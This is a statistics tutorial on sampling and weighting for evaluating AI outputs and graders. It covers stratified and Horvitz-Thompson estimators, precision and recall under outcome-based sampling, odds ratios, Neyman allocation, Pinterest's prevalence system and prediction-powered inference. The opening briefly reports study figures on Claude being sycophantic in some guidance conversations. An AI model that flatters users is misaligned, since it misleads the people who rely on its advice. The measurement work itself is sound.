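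The 9% rate is also specific to guidance conversations and doesn't describe Claude's conversations in general. Sycophantic guidance makes up about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations, so the overall sycophancy rate is at least that high. The data again can't identify the overall rate, because the study gives no sycophancy rate for the 94% of conversations that aren't guidance.

The relation between rates and shares can also be used to check published figures. Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% "on average across other domains". If about 15% of all guidance conversations contained pushback, the overall sycophancy rate would be 10.4%, and rounding can't explain the difference from the reported overall rate of 9%. Even allowing for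 rounding, the figures fit only if the share with pushback was about 11% or less. Perhaps the 15% is an average that counts every domain equally, and the biggest domains have less pushback. The two analyses may also have used different sets of conversations.

### When an equal-weight average is what you want

A plain average of category failure rates is arguably a reasonable figure to report, because it is what the overall failure rate would be if all the categories were equally common. Machine learning researchers often report this *macro-average*, and MLCommons gives each hazard a weight of one twelfth in its top-level grade. A benchmark also has no traffic of its own from which to derive other weights.

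The objection is right that the plain average means something, because an equal mixture of clearly defined groups has a definite expected rate. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* slightly overstates the case in saying that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of groups "estimates no well-defined quantity". The paper later describes such a number better, as an answer to a question about the researcher's chosen mixture rather than about the population the items came from.

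A plain average also has a practical advantage over $P$, because it stays the same when only the category shares change. An average with any other fixed weights, such as last year's shares, would too, so this is a reason to keep the weights constant but not to make them equal. Epidemiologists use fixed weights for a similar reason when they compare death rates between countries. They apply each country's death rates by age to one standard age distribution, so that a country doesn't look unhealthy just because its people are old.

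The case for equal weights in particular is usually that the categories matter equally. This is a stronger judgement than it sounds. If $s_k$ is the seriousness of one failure in category $k$, the average harm per output is

$$\sum_k W_k\, s_k\, p_k$$

This is proportional to the plain average only if $s_k$ is proportional to $1/W_k$, meaning that a failure's seriousness is inversely proportional to its category's share of traffic. In the invented product, with equal weights, one weapons failure counts as much as 900 failures on everyday requests or 19 on legal and financial advice. The first number may well be reasonable, and the second may even be too low. But the evaluator chose neither number. Both come from the traffic and would change if weapons questions became twice as common. An evaluator who thinks some failures are worse than others would do better to state the seriousness weights.

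The plain average also depends on how the evaluator defines the categories. Splitting weapons into firearms and explosives, each with a 40% failure rate, raises the average from 13.1% to 18.5%. Merging weapons with legal and financial advice creates a category with an 11.5% failure rate and lowers the average to 4.7%. The model gives the same replies in every case, and $P$ remains 0.84%. A plain average is therefore hard to interpret without the list of categories, and two evaluators can compare their averages only if they used the same list.

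The equal-weight average is still legitimate if it is described correctly. For the invented product, 13.1% is "the average failure rate over four topics, counting each topic equally", not the share of all replies on which the model failed. This wording makes it clear that the figure doesn't reflect how common each topic is. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* includes a similar clarification for an older set of 2,000 sentences. Half of them had scored high on a dictionary of grievance terms and half had scored low, and raters found signs of grievance in 34% of the whole set. According to the caption, this result describes the chosen 50/50 mixture and is not a population estimate.

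## Sampling by outcome or by grader score

The two halves of that older set differ in their scores on the grievance dictionary, the tool that the set was meant to test. Evaluators of language models do something similar when they check 200 outputs that an automatic grader flagged as failures and 200 that it didn't. Sampling by topic is different, because a request's topic, such as weapons, is fixed before the model responds, while the grader's flag depends on the output.

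Sampling by result is often the only affordable way to study failures. If one output in a hundred fails, a random sample of 400 contains about four failures. But it changes which quantities the sample can estimate. Three rates describe a grader's accuracy:

- **Precision** is the fraction of flagged outputs that really fail.
- **Recall** is the fraction of failing outputs that the grader flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the fraction of passing outputs that it flags.

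As with topics, a rate calculated inside one group is sound, but a rate that combines groups needs weights.

| Equal numbers from each | Sound without weights | Needs the population's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Failure rate within each topic | Overall failure rate |
| Grader's label (flagged or unflagged) | Precision; failure rate among unflagged outputs | Overall failure rate; recall; false positive rate |
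| True label (failing or passing) | Recall; false positive rate | Overall failure rate; precision |

### Checking what a grader flags

Suppose a grader labels 1,000,000 outputs from another invented product and flags 5% of them. People check 200 random flagged outputs and find 120 true failures. They also check 200 random unflagged outputs and find 4. We assume for now that the people are always right.

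| | Fail | Pass | Outputs that each check stands for | Estimated failures in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (50,000) | 120 | 80 | 250 | 30,000 |
| Unflagged (950,000) | 4 | 196 | 4,750 | 19,000 |

Adding up the 400 checked outputs without weights gives a prevalence of 124/400, or 31%, and a recall of 120/124, or 97%. Weighting each checked output by the number of outputs it represents gives a prevalence of 4.9% and a recall of 30,000/49,000, or 61%. Precision is 60% either way, because it depends only on flagged outputs.

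The unweighted recall is too high because a failure that the grader missed was only one nineteenth as likely to be sampled as one it flagged. A developer who believed the 97% figure would think that the grader misses about one failure in thirty, when it misses about two in five. The unweighted false positive rate is also too high, at 29% instead of 2.1%.

The corrected recall is still very uncertain, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the four missed failures. Write $W_f$ and $W_u$ for the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs, and $p_f$ and $p_u$ for their failure rates. The odds of recall (caught failures divided by missed ones) are

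$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{W_f\,p_f}{W_u\,p_u}$$

The shares are known exactly, since the grader labeled everything. The variance of the logarithm of these odds is then approximately

$$\frac{1-p_f}{120} + \frac{1-p_u}{4} = 0.003 + 0.245$$

where 120 and 4 are the failures found in each group. The unflagged group contributes about 99% of the total. The 95% interval for recall runs from 37% to 81%. If the people had found three missed failures instead of four, the estimate would have been 68%, and with five it would have been 56%. A disagreement over how to label one borderline output can therefore move recall by about six points.

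Recall would still be uncertain if none of the 200 sampled unflagged outputs were failures. The estimate would be 100%, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8% among all unflagged outputs, and so with a recall as low as 63%.

An evaluator who mainly wants to know recall should check more unflagged outputs. If 400 outputs can be checked in total, the best split for recall is about 42 flagged and 358 unflagged. This narrows the recall interval only to 42–77% and leaves precision with a margin of about 15 points. Keeping the 200 flagged outputs and checking 800 unflagged ones would give a recall interval of roughly 49–72%.

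### Sampling across the grader's scores

Many graders give a score as well as a flag, and the failures they miss probably tend to have scores just below the threshold. The evaluator can divide the outputs into score bands and sample each one, so that the bands likely to contain missed failures get more checks than they would in a random sample.

Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) sampled by model score in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*. The Reserve Bank of Australia has notes from about 22,000 interviews with firms, and a small language model gives each paragraph a probability of being about wages. Only 7% of paragraphs score above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 of them. The researchers instead divided the scores into ten bands, drew the same number of paragraphs from each, and weighted each band by its share of the population, $N_i/N$.

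The bands have equal widths, although they are called deciles, and the lowest one (scores up to 0.1) holds about 70% of the paragraphs. True deciles would each hold 10%, so a sample with the same number of paragraphs from each would need no weights.

To test the design, Gray and colleagues simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs and drew 600 from it 1,000 times each with random sampling and with equal draws. Both methods were right on average. Equal draws reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 for recall and from 0.045 to 0.036 for precision. These figures look like standard deviations, although the researchers label them variances. With about 40 wage paragraphs in a random sample, a recall of 95% should have a standard deviation of about 0.034. If the figures are standard deviations, equal draws estimated recall about as well as a random sample nearly six times as large.

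That gain depends on low-scoring paragraphs very rarely being about wages, which the researchers assumed in the simulation based on spot checks of the real data. The lowest band holds 70% of the population but gets only 60 draws. In a sample with the simulation's typical figures, finding one wage paragraph in that band would lower the estimated recall from 95% to about 81%. If such paragraphs were more common than the researchers assumed, drawing equally from each band could do worse than drawing at random.

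The language model had 96% precision and 73% recall for the topics of wages and labour on 600 real paragraphs, measured against the consensus of three experts. A keyword list had 89% precision and 97% recall. A few heavily weighted paragraphs may account for much of the large gap in recall.

The correct way to estimate a population's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is to weight the counts of caught failures, false alarms and misses, then calculate F1 from the totals. In the example above, this gives 61%. The formula that Gray and colleagues print instead calculates an F1 score for each of the ten bands and averages the scores by band share. Applied to the example, that approach would give 3.8%, because the grader's F1 score is 75% among flagged outputs and zero among unflagged ones, where it catches nothing. Gray and colleagues probably used the correct method, because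 they describe weights for individual paragraphs and their scores are far too high to have come from the printed formula.

### Agreement between a judge and people

Evaluators often check a model judge by measuring its agreement with people, but that agreement also depends on the mix of outputs in the sample. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* addresses this with a disclaimer rather than by weighting the results. Its researchers drew equally from nine models and spread the items evenly over the levels of the judge's scores, so that borderline answers would be as well represented as common ones. Five experts then labeled 135 items for each of three kinds of score without seeing the judge's labels. The judges' labels matched the experts' combined verdict on 89% of items for whether a model had reproduced a known formula from memory, on 92% of individual checks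 for scientific validity, and on 67% of items for a five-level score of how much of a hidden law the model had recovered.

The researchers correctly state that these figures describe the judges' reliability on the validation sample, not their average agreement over the benchmark's raw output. They could probably have estimated that average too, because the judges had already scored the whole benchmark and the share of outputs at each score level was therefore available.

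They also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa still depends on the mixture. In the grader example, it is 0.58 in the sample of 400 and 0.59 after weighting, but these values are close only by coincidence. If the grader flagged 1% of outputs instead of 5%, with the same failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs, the sample would look the same but the weighted kappa would be 0.33.

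Comparing the judge with people on the same items is safer, because the mixture then affects both. The judges' kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 each fall within the corresponding range for pairs of experts, although the 0.82, for validity, is at the bottom of its range, 0.82 to 0.91.

### A separate sample for each quantity

An evaluator can also avoid weights by drawing a separate sample for each question. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* uses 1,500 random sentences to estimate how common grievance is, another 950 with dictionary scores of at least 0.30 to check how often a high score is right, and 950 with scores of at most 0.05 to find what the dictionary misses. The researchers drew the random sample before they ran the dictionary, so the scores couldn't affect which sentences it included.

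The older set shows why they took this precaution. Its low-scoring half was labeled "random", but none of those 1,000 sentences scored above 0.05, and 985 scored exactly zero. Raters still found signs of grievance in 228 of them, compared with 457 of the 1,000 high-scoring sentences. Someone who treated the pool as representative of all text might calculate the dictionary's recall as 457/685, or 67%. If high-scoring sentences were a tenth of all text and low-scoring ones the rest, recall would be 18%.

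The low-scoring half was also useless for testing how well the dictionary ranks sentences, because nearly all the sentences in it had the same score. A common measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It was 0.686 in the high-scoring half and 0.500, which is chance level, in the low-scoring half.

Weights couldn't combine the old halves with the new random sample, even if the shares were known. Raters found grievance in 12.9% of sentences in the random sample, compared with 22.8% in the old low-scoring half. Both rates could be true of one population only if sentences scoring between 0.05 and 0.30 made up at least 43% of it and contained almost no grievance. More likely, the two sets of raters applied different standards, or the sentences came from different sources. The raters of the old set saw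 each sentence without the post around it, and the 22.8% counts even slight or ambiguous signs. Reweighting works only when the raters applied the same standard in every group.

### Equal numbers of failing and passing outputs

Test sets for graders often contain equal numbers of known failing and known passing outputs. Suppose a new grader flags 180 of 200 failing outputs and 10 of 200 passing ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, and neither rate depends on the proportion of failing outputs in the set. Its precision on the set is 180/190, or about 95%.

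Now use the grader on 1,000,000 outputs of which 1% fail. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 failures and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 passing outputs. Precision is 9,000/58,500, or 15%. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false positive rate and $P$ is the overall failure rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,P}{r\,P + f\,(1-P)}$$

*Analyzing the Relationship between Cohort and Case-Control Study Results* derives the same formula for medical studies, where it gives the incidence of a disease among people exposed to a risk factor. The exposed people correspond to the flagged outputs.

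When failures are rare, a balanced set also has too few passing outputs to measure the false positive rate precisely enough. Ten flags among 200 passing outputs are compatible with a rate from 2.4% to 9.0%, so precision at a 1% failure rate could be from about 9% to 27%. For even half of the grader's flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%, or fewer than two false alarms in 200. To test for that, the evaluator needs many more passing outputs than failing ones, but passing outputs are easy to find.

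The failing outputs are harder to collect, and how they are collected can bias the estimate of recall. If the evaluator found them by reading outputs that the same grader had flagged, the grader's recall would be 100% by construction. If they came from user complaints, recall would measure how well the grader detects failures that users notice and report.

### Odds ratios from balanced samples

Epidemiologists have long used balanced samples to study rare diseases. In a *case-control study* they recruit people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls), then compare how often each group was exposed to a risk factor. The researchers choose how many cases and controls to recruit, so they can't use the study to estimate how common the disease is. But Jerome Cornfield showed in 1951 that they can use it to measure how strongly the exposure is associated with the disease.

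An evaluator can use the same method to find which features are associated with failure. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 failing and 400 passing replies from the original invented product, where 0.84% of replies fail, and counts how many in each group give legal or financial advice. The sample counts below are rounded expected values.

| | Failing, population | Passing, population | Failing, sample | Passing, sample |
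|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial advice | 1,900 | 17,100 | 90 | 7 |
| Other topics | 6,500 | 974,500 | 310 | 393 |
| Total | 8,400 | 991,600 | 400 | 400 |

The failure rates in the sample are far higher than the true rates. They are 93% for legal and financial advice and 44% for other topics, when the true rates are 10% and 0.66%. The ratio between the two categories is also wrong, at about 2 instead of 15.

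The *odds ratio* does survive. The odds of failure are the number of failing replies divided by the number of passing ones, and the odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for the other. Call the four population counts $a$ and $b$ (failing and passing, with the feature) and $c$ and $d$ (failing and passing, without it). If the evaluator samples a fraction $\pi_1$ of failing replies and $\pi_0$ of passing ones, the expected odds in the sample give

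$$\frac{(\pi_1 a)/(\pi_0 b)}{(\pi_1 c)/(\pi_0 d)} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

The sampling fractions cancel in the odds ratio, which is 16.7 in the population and 16.3 when computed from the rounded sample counts. The 95% interval is wide, from about 7 to 36, mainly because the sample contains only seven passing replies with legal or financial advice. A simple random sample of 800 would be even less precise, because it would contain only about seven failing replies across all topics.

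When failures are rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the *relative risk*, the ratio of the two failure rates. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, defended the use of the odds ratio in medicine for this reason. In their example, 1% of people without a trait and 2.5% of people with it get a disease, so the relative risk is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54. For legal and financial advice, the relative risk is 15.1 and the odds ratio is 16.7. The approximation is poor for weapons replies, 40% of which fail. They are 50 times as likely to fail as other replies, but the odds ratio is 83.

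An evaluator who wants to study several features at once can use logistic regression, which models the log odds of failure as an intercept plus a coefficient for each feature:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{fail})}{1-\Pr(\text{fail})} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

Each coefficient $\beta$ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, use Bayes' theorem to show what happens when the researcher samples by outcome. The same model holds in the sample with the same coefficients, and only the intercept changes, to

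$$\alpha^* = \alpha + \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$$

This derivation assumes that each person enters the study independently, but most studies fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance. According to Breslow and Day, Anderson had noticed by 1972 that the usual estimates and standard errors remain correct under this design when the features are discrete. Prentice and Pyke (1979) proved the general case in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. A researcher can therefore analyze a case-control sample with ordinary logistic regression, as if the data came from following people forward in time.

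In the example, the coefficient for legal and financial advice is 2.81 in both the population and the sample. The intercept is −5.01 in the population and −0.24 in the sample, so a model fitted to the sample would predict a 44% chance of failure for replies on other topics. Subtracting 4.77 from the sample intercept would correct every prediction. But with equal numbers of failing and passing replies, this shift equals $\log((1-P)/P)$, so calculating it requires the overall failure rate, $P$. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* similarly notes that researchers studying rare diseases could recover absolute risks from the sample if they knew what fraction of the healthy population they had sampled, but they usually don't know this.

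The result also requires that selection depend only on the outcome, not on the features under study. User reports can easily violate this requirement. If users report 40% of failing replies about legal and financial matters and 10% of other failing replies, a sample of reported failures would give an odds ratio of about 67 instead of 17. Breslow and Day allow the sampling fractions to differ between strata if the analysis gives each stratum its own intercept. With an intercept for each topic, an evaluator could still use these reports to study how the length of a reply relates to failure, if users were equally likely to report short and long failing replies on the same topic. The evaluator could not estimate the differences between topics, because the intercepts would combine them with the differences in reporting.

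## Reweighting to estimate prevalence

An equal-size sample can still give the overall failure rate if the evaluator knows each category's share of the population. Putting the estimated failure rates into the identity $P = \sum_k W_k p_k$ gives the *stratified estimator*:

$$\hat P = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

In the invented example this gives 0.84%. The estimator is unbiased however the evaluator divides the sample among the categories, but the division does affect how much $\hat P$ varies from one sample to the next. The categories' samples are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of the category's share:

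$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

(This ignores the correction for sampling a large fraction of a category, which hardly matters here.)

The standard error for the equal-size sample is 0.32 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.5%, which is wide for 1,600 graded replies. About 96% of the variance comes from the 400 everyday replies. Only two of them failed, but those two account for more than half of the estimate. The 400 weapons replies contribute almost nothing to the variance because they represent 0.1% of the traffic, so grading more of them wouldn't make the estimate noticeably more precise.

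### Weighting each output

Horvitz and Thompson (1952) extended the idea to any design in which each output $i$ has a known chance of selection, $\pi_i$. Each sampled output gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, the number of outputs in the population that it stands for. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimator is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

In the equal-size sample, each everyday reply represents 2,250 replies, each health reply 200, each reply with legal or financial advice 47.5, and each weapons reply 2.5. Weighted this way, the 210 failures add up to 4,500 + 1,600 + 1,900 + 400, or 8,400. The estimator is unbiased because output $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its expected contribution is $y_i$.

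When each category has a fixed sample size, this is equivalent to the stratified estimator. It is more useful when the chance of selection depends on several things at once, such as the topic, the language and a grader's score, and no short list of categories describes the design.

The evaluator may not know $N$, or may not control exactly how many outputs enter the sample. A logging system might keep each everyday reply with probability 1/2,250, for instance, and end up with 430 of them one month and 370 the next. The *ratio estimator* handles both problems by estimating the size of the population from the same weights:

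$$\hat P_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} 1/\pi_i}$$

Without this division, a month in which the system happened to keep extra replies would seem to have more failures. The ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The ratio can also estimate failure rates for groups whose size is unknown, such as replies longer than 500 words. In the example's equal-size sample, the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000, so both formulas give 0.84%.

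### What reweighting assumes

The evaluator has to know the category shares. Wrong shares bias the estimate no matter how large the sample is, and estimating the shares adds more error.

The evaluator also has to sample randomly within each category. Weights correct for how many outputs the evaluator took from a category, but not for which ones. If the evaluator picked the 400 most alarming weapons replies, or used prompts written to make the model fail, $\hat p_k$ would not estimate $p_k$, and multiplying it by the category's correct share wouldn't fix that.

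Missing grades can bias the results from a randomly drawn sample. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Yi Liu explains how YouTube measures policy violations and warns that early results will understate prevalence if violating videos take longer to review. Suppose graders finish only 200 of the 400 everyday replies by the deadline. Each finished reply must now stand for 4,500 replies instead of 2,250. If the unfinished replies are more likely to fail than the finished ones, the estimate will be too low.

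Finally, every output in the population needs some chance of being selected. If the graders read only English and 5% of replies are in other languages, reweighting the English replies can't show how often the others fail. If the estimated failure rate for English replies is 0.84%, $P$ could be anywhere from 0.80%, if none of the other replies fail, to 5.8%, if all of them do. Automatic rules can create such gaps by accident. If the sampling rate for a range of classifier scores depends on how many violations reviewers found there in the past, a range with no past violations gets a rate of zero, and reviewers will never find any there later.

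### The cost in precision

A simple random sample of 1,600 replies would estimate $P$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/1600}$, or 0.23 points. The equal-size sample has a standard error of 0.32 points, so its variance is about twice as large, a design effect of 2.0. Its 1,600 replies therefore estimate $P$ about as precisely as 800 randomly chosen ones would. This figure of 800 is the *effective sample size*, the number of outputs divided by the design effect.

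The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed an approximation that requires only the weights, $w_i = 1/\pi_i$:

$$\text{design effect} \approx \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

For the equal-size sample this gives 3.3 and an effective sample size of 490. The approximation understates the effective sample size here because it assumes that the outcome varies equally among all outputs, whatever their weights. Everyday replies have by far the largest weights, but nearly all of them pass, so their variance, $p(1-p)$, is 0.0050, compared with 0.0083 for the whole population. Kish's formula would overstate the effective sample size if the most heavily weighted outputs were unusually variable.

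An evaluator who has already graded the sample should therefore calculate the variance from the results. Kish's formula is most useful for planning, before there are results, or for detecting when a few outputs have extreme weights.

### Choosing the sample sizes

For a fixed total $n$, the variance of $\hat P$ is smallest when each category's sample size is proportional to its share times its standard deviation, $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$:

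$$n_k = n\,\frac{W_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j W_j\,\sigma_j}$$

This is *Neyman allocation*. Unlike the rule for comparing two categories, it includes the shares, which changes the answer completely, as the table shows.

| Design for 1,600 replies | A | B | C | D | Standard error of P (points) | Design effect | Margin on the gap between D and C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for all six comparisons | 110 | 220 | 480 | 780 | 0.61 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
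| Equal sizes | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 200 each, the rest proportional | 920 | 264 | 215 | 201 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 7.9 |
| Proportional | 1,440 | 128 | 30 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.96 | unusable |
| Neyman | 1,256 | 222 | 113 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | about 31 |

The best design for comparing the categories samples 780 weapons replies, while Neyman allocation, the best design for estimating prevalence, samples only 10. Using the comparison design to estimate $P$ would triple the standard error. Neyman allocation would give a margin of error of about 31 points when comparing weapons with legal advice, where the gap is 30 points.

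Neyman allocation isn't much better than proportional allocation in this example and, unlike proportional allocation, it requires the evaluator to guess the failure rates in advance. If the evaluator expected everyday requests to fail 0.05% of the time instead of 0.5%, the formula would assign them only about 858 replies. The standard error would then be 0.23 points, slightly worse than with proportional allocation.

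The third row shows a compromise in which the evaluator takes 200 replies from every category, then divides the other 800 in proportion to the shares. The standard error of $P$ is almost the same as under proportional allocation, but the sample has 201 weapons replies instead of two. The margin on the gap between weapons and legal advice is 7.9 points, which is wider than with equal sizes but still far smaller than the gap. The standard error of $P$ changes so little because everyday replies still make up more than half of the sample, and the 136 extra health replies and 185 extra legal replies recover most of the precision lost by sampling fewer everyday replies.

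Yi Liu describes a general version of this idea, called *defensive* sampling. A fraction $\lambda$ of the draws follows the population's own distribution, and the rest follow whatever design the evaluator prefers. Each output's weight is then at most $1/\lambda$ times its weight in a simple random sample. For the compromise in the table, $\lambda$ is one half, so the limit is 2. Everyday replies come closest to it, at about 1.6, compared with 3.6 in the equal-size sample. The limit protects the estimate when the evaluator has badly misjudged where the failures are.

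### When the largest category has no failures

All these standard errors assume known failure rates. In practice, the evaluator uses the sample's rates in the variance formula, which can make the standard errors very inaccurate when a large category has few failures.

In about 13% of equal-size samples, none of the 400 everyday replies would fail. The estimate of $P$ would then come only from the other three categories and be about 0.39%. Because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero for everyday requests, their estimated variance would also be zero, and the calculated standard error would fall from 0.32 points to 0.06. The evaluator would report an interval of roughly 0.27% to 0.51%, which excludes the true value of 0.84%.

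With no failures among 400 replies, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%. Everyday requests are 90% of the traffic, so a failure rate of 0.75% there would add 0.67 percentage points to $P$ and bring it to almost 1.1%. If there were no failures among the 400 weapons replies, the same upper bound would add less than 0.001 points.

Yi Liu found the same problem in a simulated example with 1,000 videos. When the low-risk group contained no violations, the calculated standard error was 40% too small on average. Concentrating the sample on risky videos makes this worse because it leaves fewer videos in the low-risk group. In a second simulation, designed to resemble YouTube's problem, ordinary intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos.

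YouTube's remedy is the *stratified Wilson interval*. In effect, it adds a few imaginary failures and passes to each group, so that a count of zero no longer implies certainty. The number added depends on the width of the overall interval. In the simulations, this interval was slightly too cautious but much more reliable than the ordinary one. An evaluator can also make the problem rarer by grading more outputs from the largest category. The compromise design grades 920 everyday replies, which lowers the chance of finding no failures among them to about 1%.

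### Pinterest's daily measurement

The designs so far use a handful of categories, but an evaluator can also give every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. A post (a "Pin") that a million people see therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. If Pin $j$ had $C_j$ views and $Y_j$ is 1 when it violates the policy, the prevalence is

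$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

1. Pinterest lists every Pin that had at least one view that day. Existing safety models give each one a risk score, $s_j$. Pins without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the population.

2. Each Pin gets a sampling weight of $C_j(s_j + \epsilon)$. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that even a Pin with a score near zero has some chance of selection. Dividing by the total of these weights gives the draw probability, $p_j$.

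3. To draw the sample, the system generates a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 for each Pin, divides $-\log U_j$ by the Pin's weight, and keeps the Pins with the smallest results. It can do this in one pass, without holding tens of millions of Pins in memory.

4. A language model labels the sampled Pins. The risk score has no influence on the label.

5. The system estimates prevalence with a ratio estimator, dividing each sampled Pin's views by its draw probability:

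$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Because $p_i$ is proportional to $C_i(s_i+\epsilon)$, the views cancel, and each sampled Pin is weighted in inverse proportion to its risk score. If two Pins have the same number of views and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about nine times as likely to be sampled and gets about a ninth of the weight if it is. If each of an AI assistant's replies has only one reader, the evaluator could sample replies by risk score alone.

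Compared with sampling by views only, using the risk score increased the proportion of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalences confidential, but Dobi and colleagues tested the design on 300,000 simulated items. With 10,000 draws, using the risk score raised violations from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%.

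Pinterest also reports Kish's effective sample size. In the simulation this was only 43% of the number of draws, although sampling by views alone would have needed more than three times as many draws to give an equally narrow interval. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't reflect that the items with the smallest weights are the most likely to be violations, which is what makes the design efficient. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider while the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in the sample.

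In these tests, an inaccurate risk score made the estimate less precise but didn't bias it, and the average error was at most 0.3% of the prevalence. The design can fail if it favors risky items too strongly. Raising the scores to the fourth power made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified scores because a few low-scoring items had weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Yi Liu shows that if the score is an accurate probability of violation, each view's chance of selection should be roughly proportional to the square root of its score. An item with a 4% chance of violating would then be twice as likely to enter the sample as one with a 1% chance. Risk scores often aren't accurate probabilities, so Pinterest tries several exponents in a pilot and uses the smallest one that finds enough violations.

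The same daily sample provides estimates for many segments, such as search results, viewers in one country, or recently posted content. For each sampled Pin, the system stores the number of views from each segment and uses that number in the estimator in place of the Pin's total views. This works even for segments defined after sampling, as long as the system has kept the draw probabilities. A small segment will still have a wide interval if few of the sampled violations were seen there. An evaluator of an AI assistant could use a weighted sample of replies in the same way to estimate failure rates by language or type of customer.

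### Adding cheap automatic labels

Risk scores help Pinterest decide what to label. If a grader has labeled every output in the population, its labels can also improve the estimate itself. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the failure rate according to the automatic grader and corrects it using a small random sample that people have also labeled. If the grader's label is $\hat y$ and $m$ outputs have human labels, the estimate is

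$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

The second term estimates the grader's bias, so the result is right on average even if the grader is not. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimator. When the grader has labeled the whole population, it is approximately

$$\frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $d$ is the fraction of outputs on which the grader and people disagree, and $b$ is the difference between the grader's failure rate and the true one.

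The variance of an estimate from human labels alone is $P(1-P)/m$, so for rare failures the correction helps only if the grader disagrees with people less often than outputs fail. In the original invented product, where 0.84% of replies fail, a grader that was right 99% of the time would make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the grader's labels by a tuning factor. When the factor is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best factor depends on how strongly the grader's labels correlate with the human ones.

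The grader from the previous section flagged 5% of outputs. Of the flagged outputs, 60% failed, as did 2% of the unflagged ones, so the estimated prevalence of failures is 4.9%. The table gives the standard error of this estimate for different ways of choosing 400 outputs for people to label.

| How the evaluator uses the grader | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Not at all: random sample of 400 | 1.08 |
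| Random sample with the full correction | 0.99 |
| Random sample with the best tuning factor (0.58) | 0.87 |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged, weighted by share | 0.96 |
| 20 flagged and 380 unflagged (proportional), weighted by share | 0.87 |
| 62 flagged and 338 unflagged (Neyman), weighted by share | 0.79 |

Proportional sampling by flag gives the same precision as the best correction because both methods remove the part of the variance that the flag explains. Once the evaluator has stratified by flag, every output in a group has the same automatic label, so a correction does not improve precision further.

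Corrections can still help when the groups are topics, because the grader's labels then vary within each group. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction separately in each category, using a separate tuning factor for each, and weight the results by category share. A grader may be reliable on factual questions but poor at judging open-ended advice, and separate factors let the evaluator rely on it only where it does well. Fisch and colleagues prove that for large samples, the variance of an estimated average is no higher than with PPI++ applied without categories.

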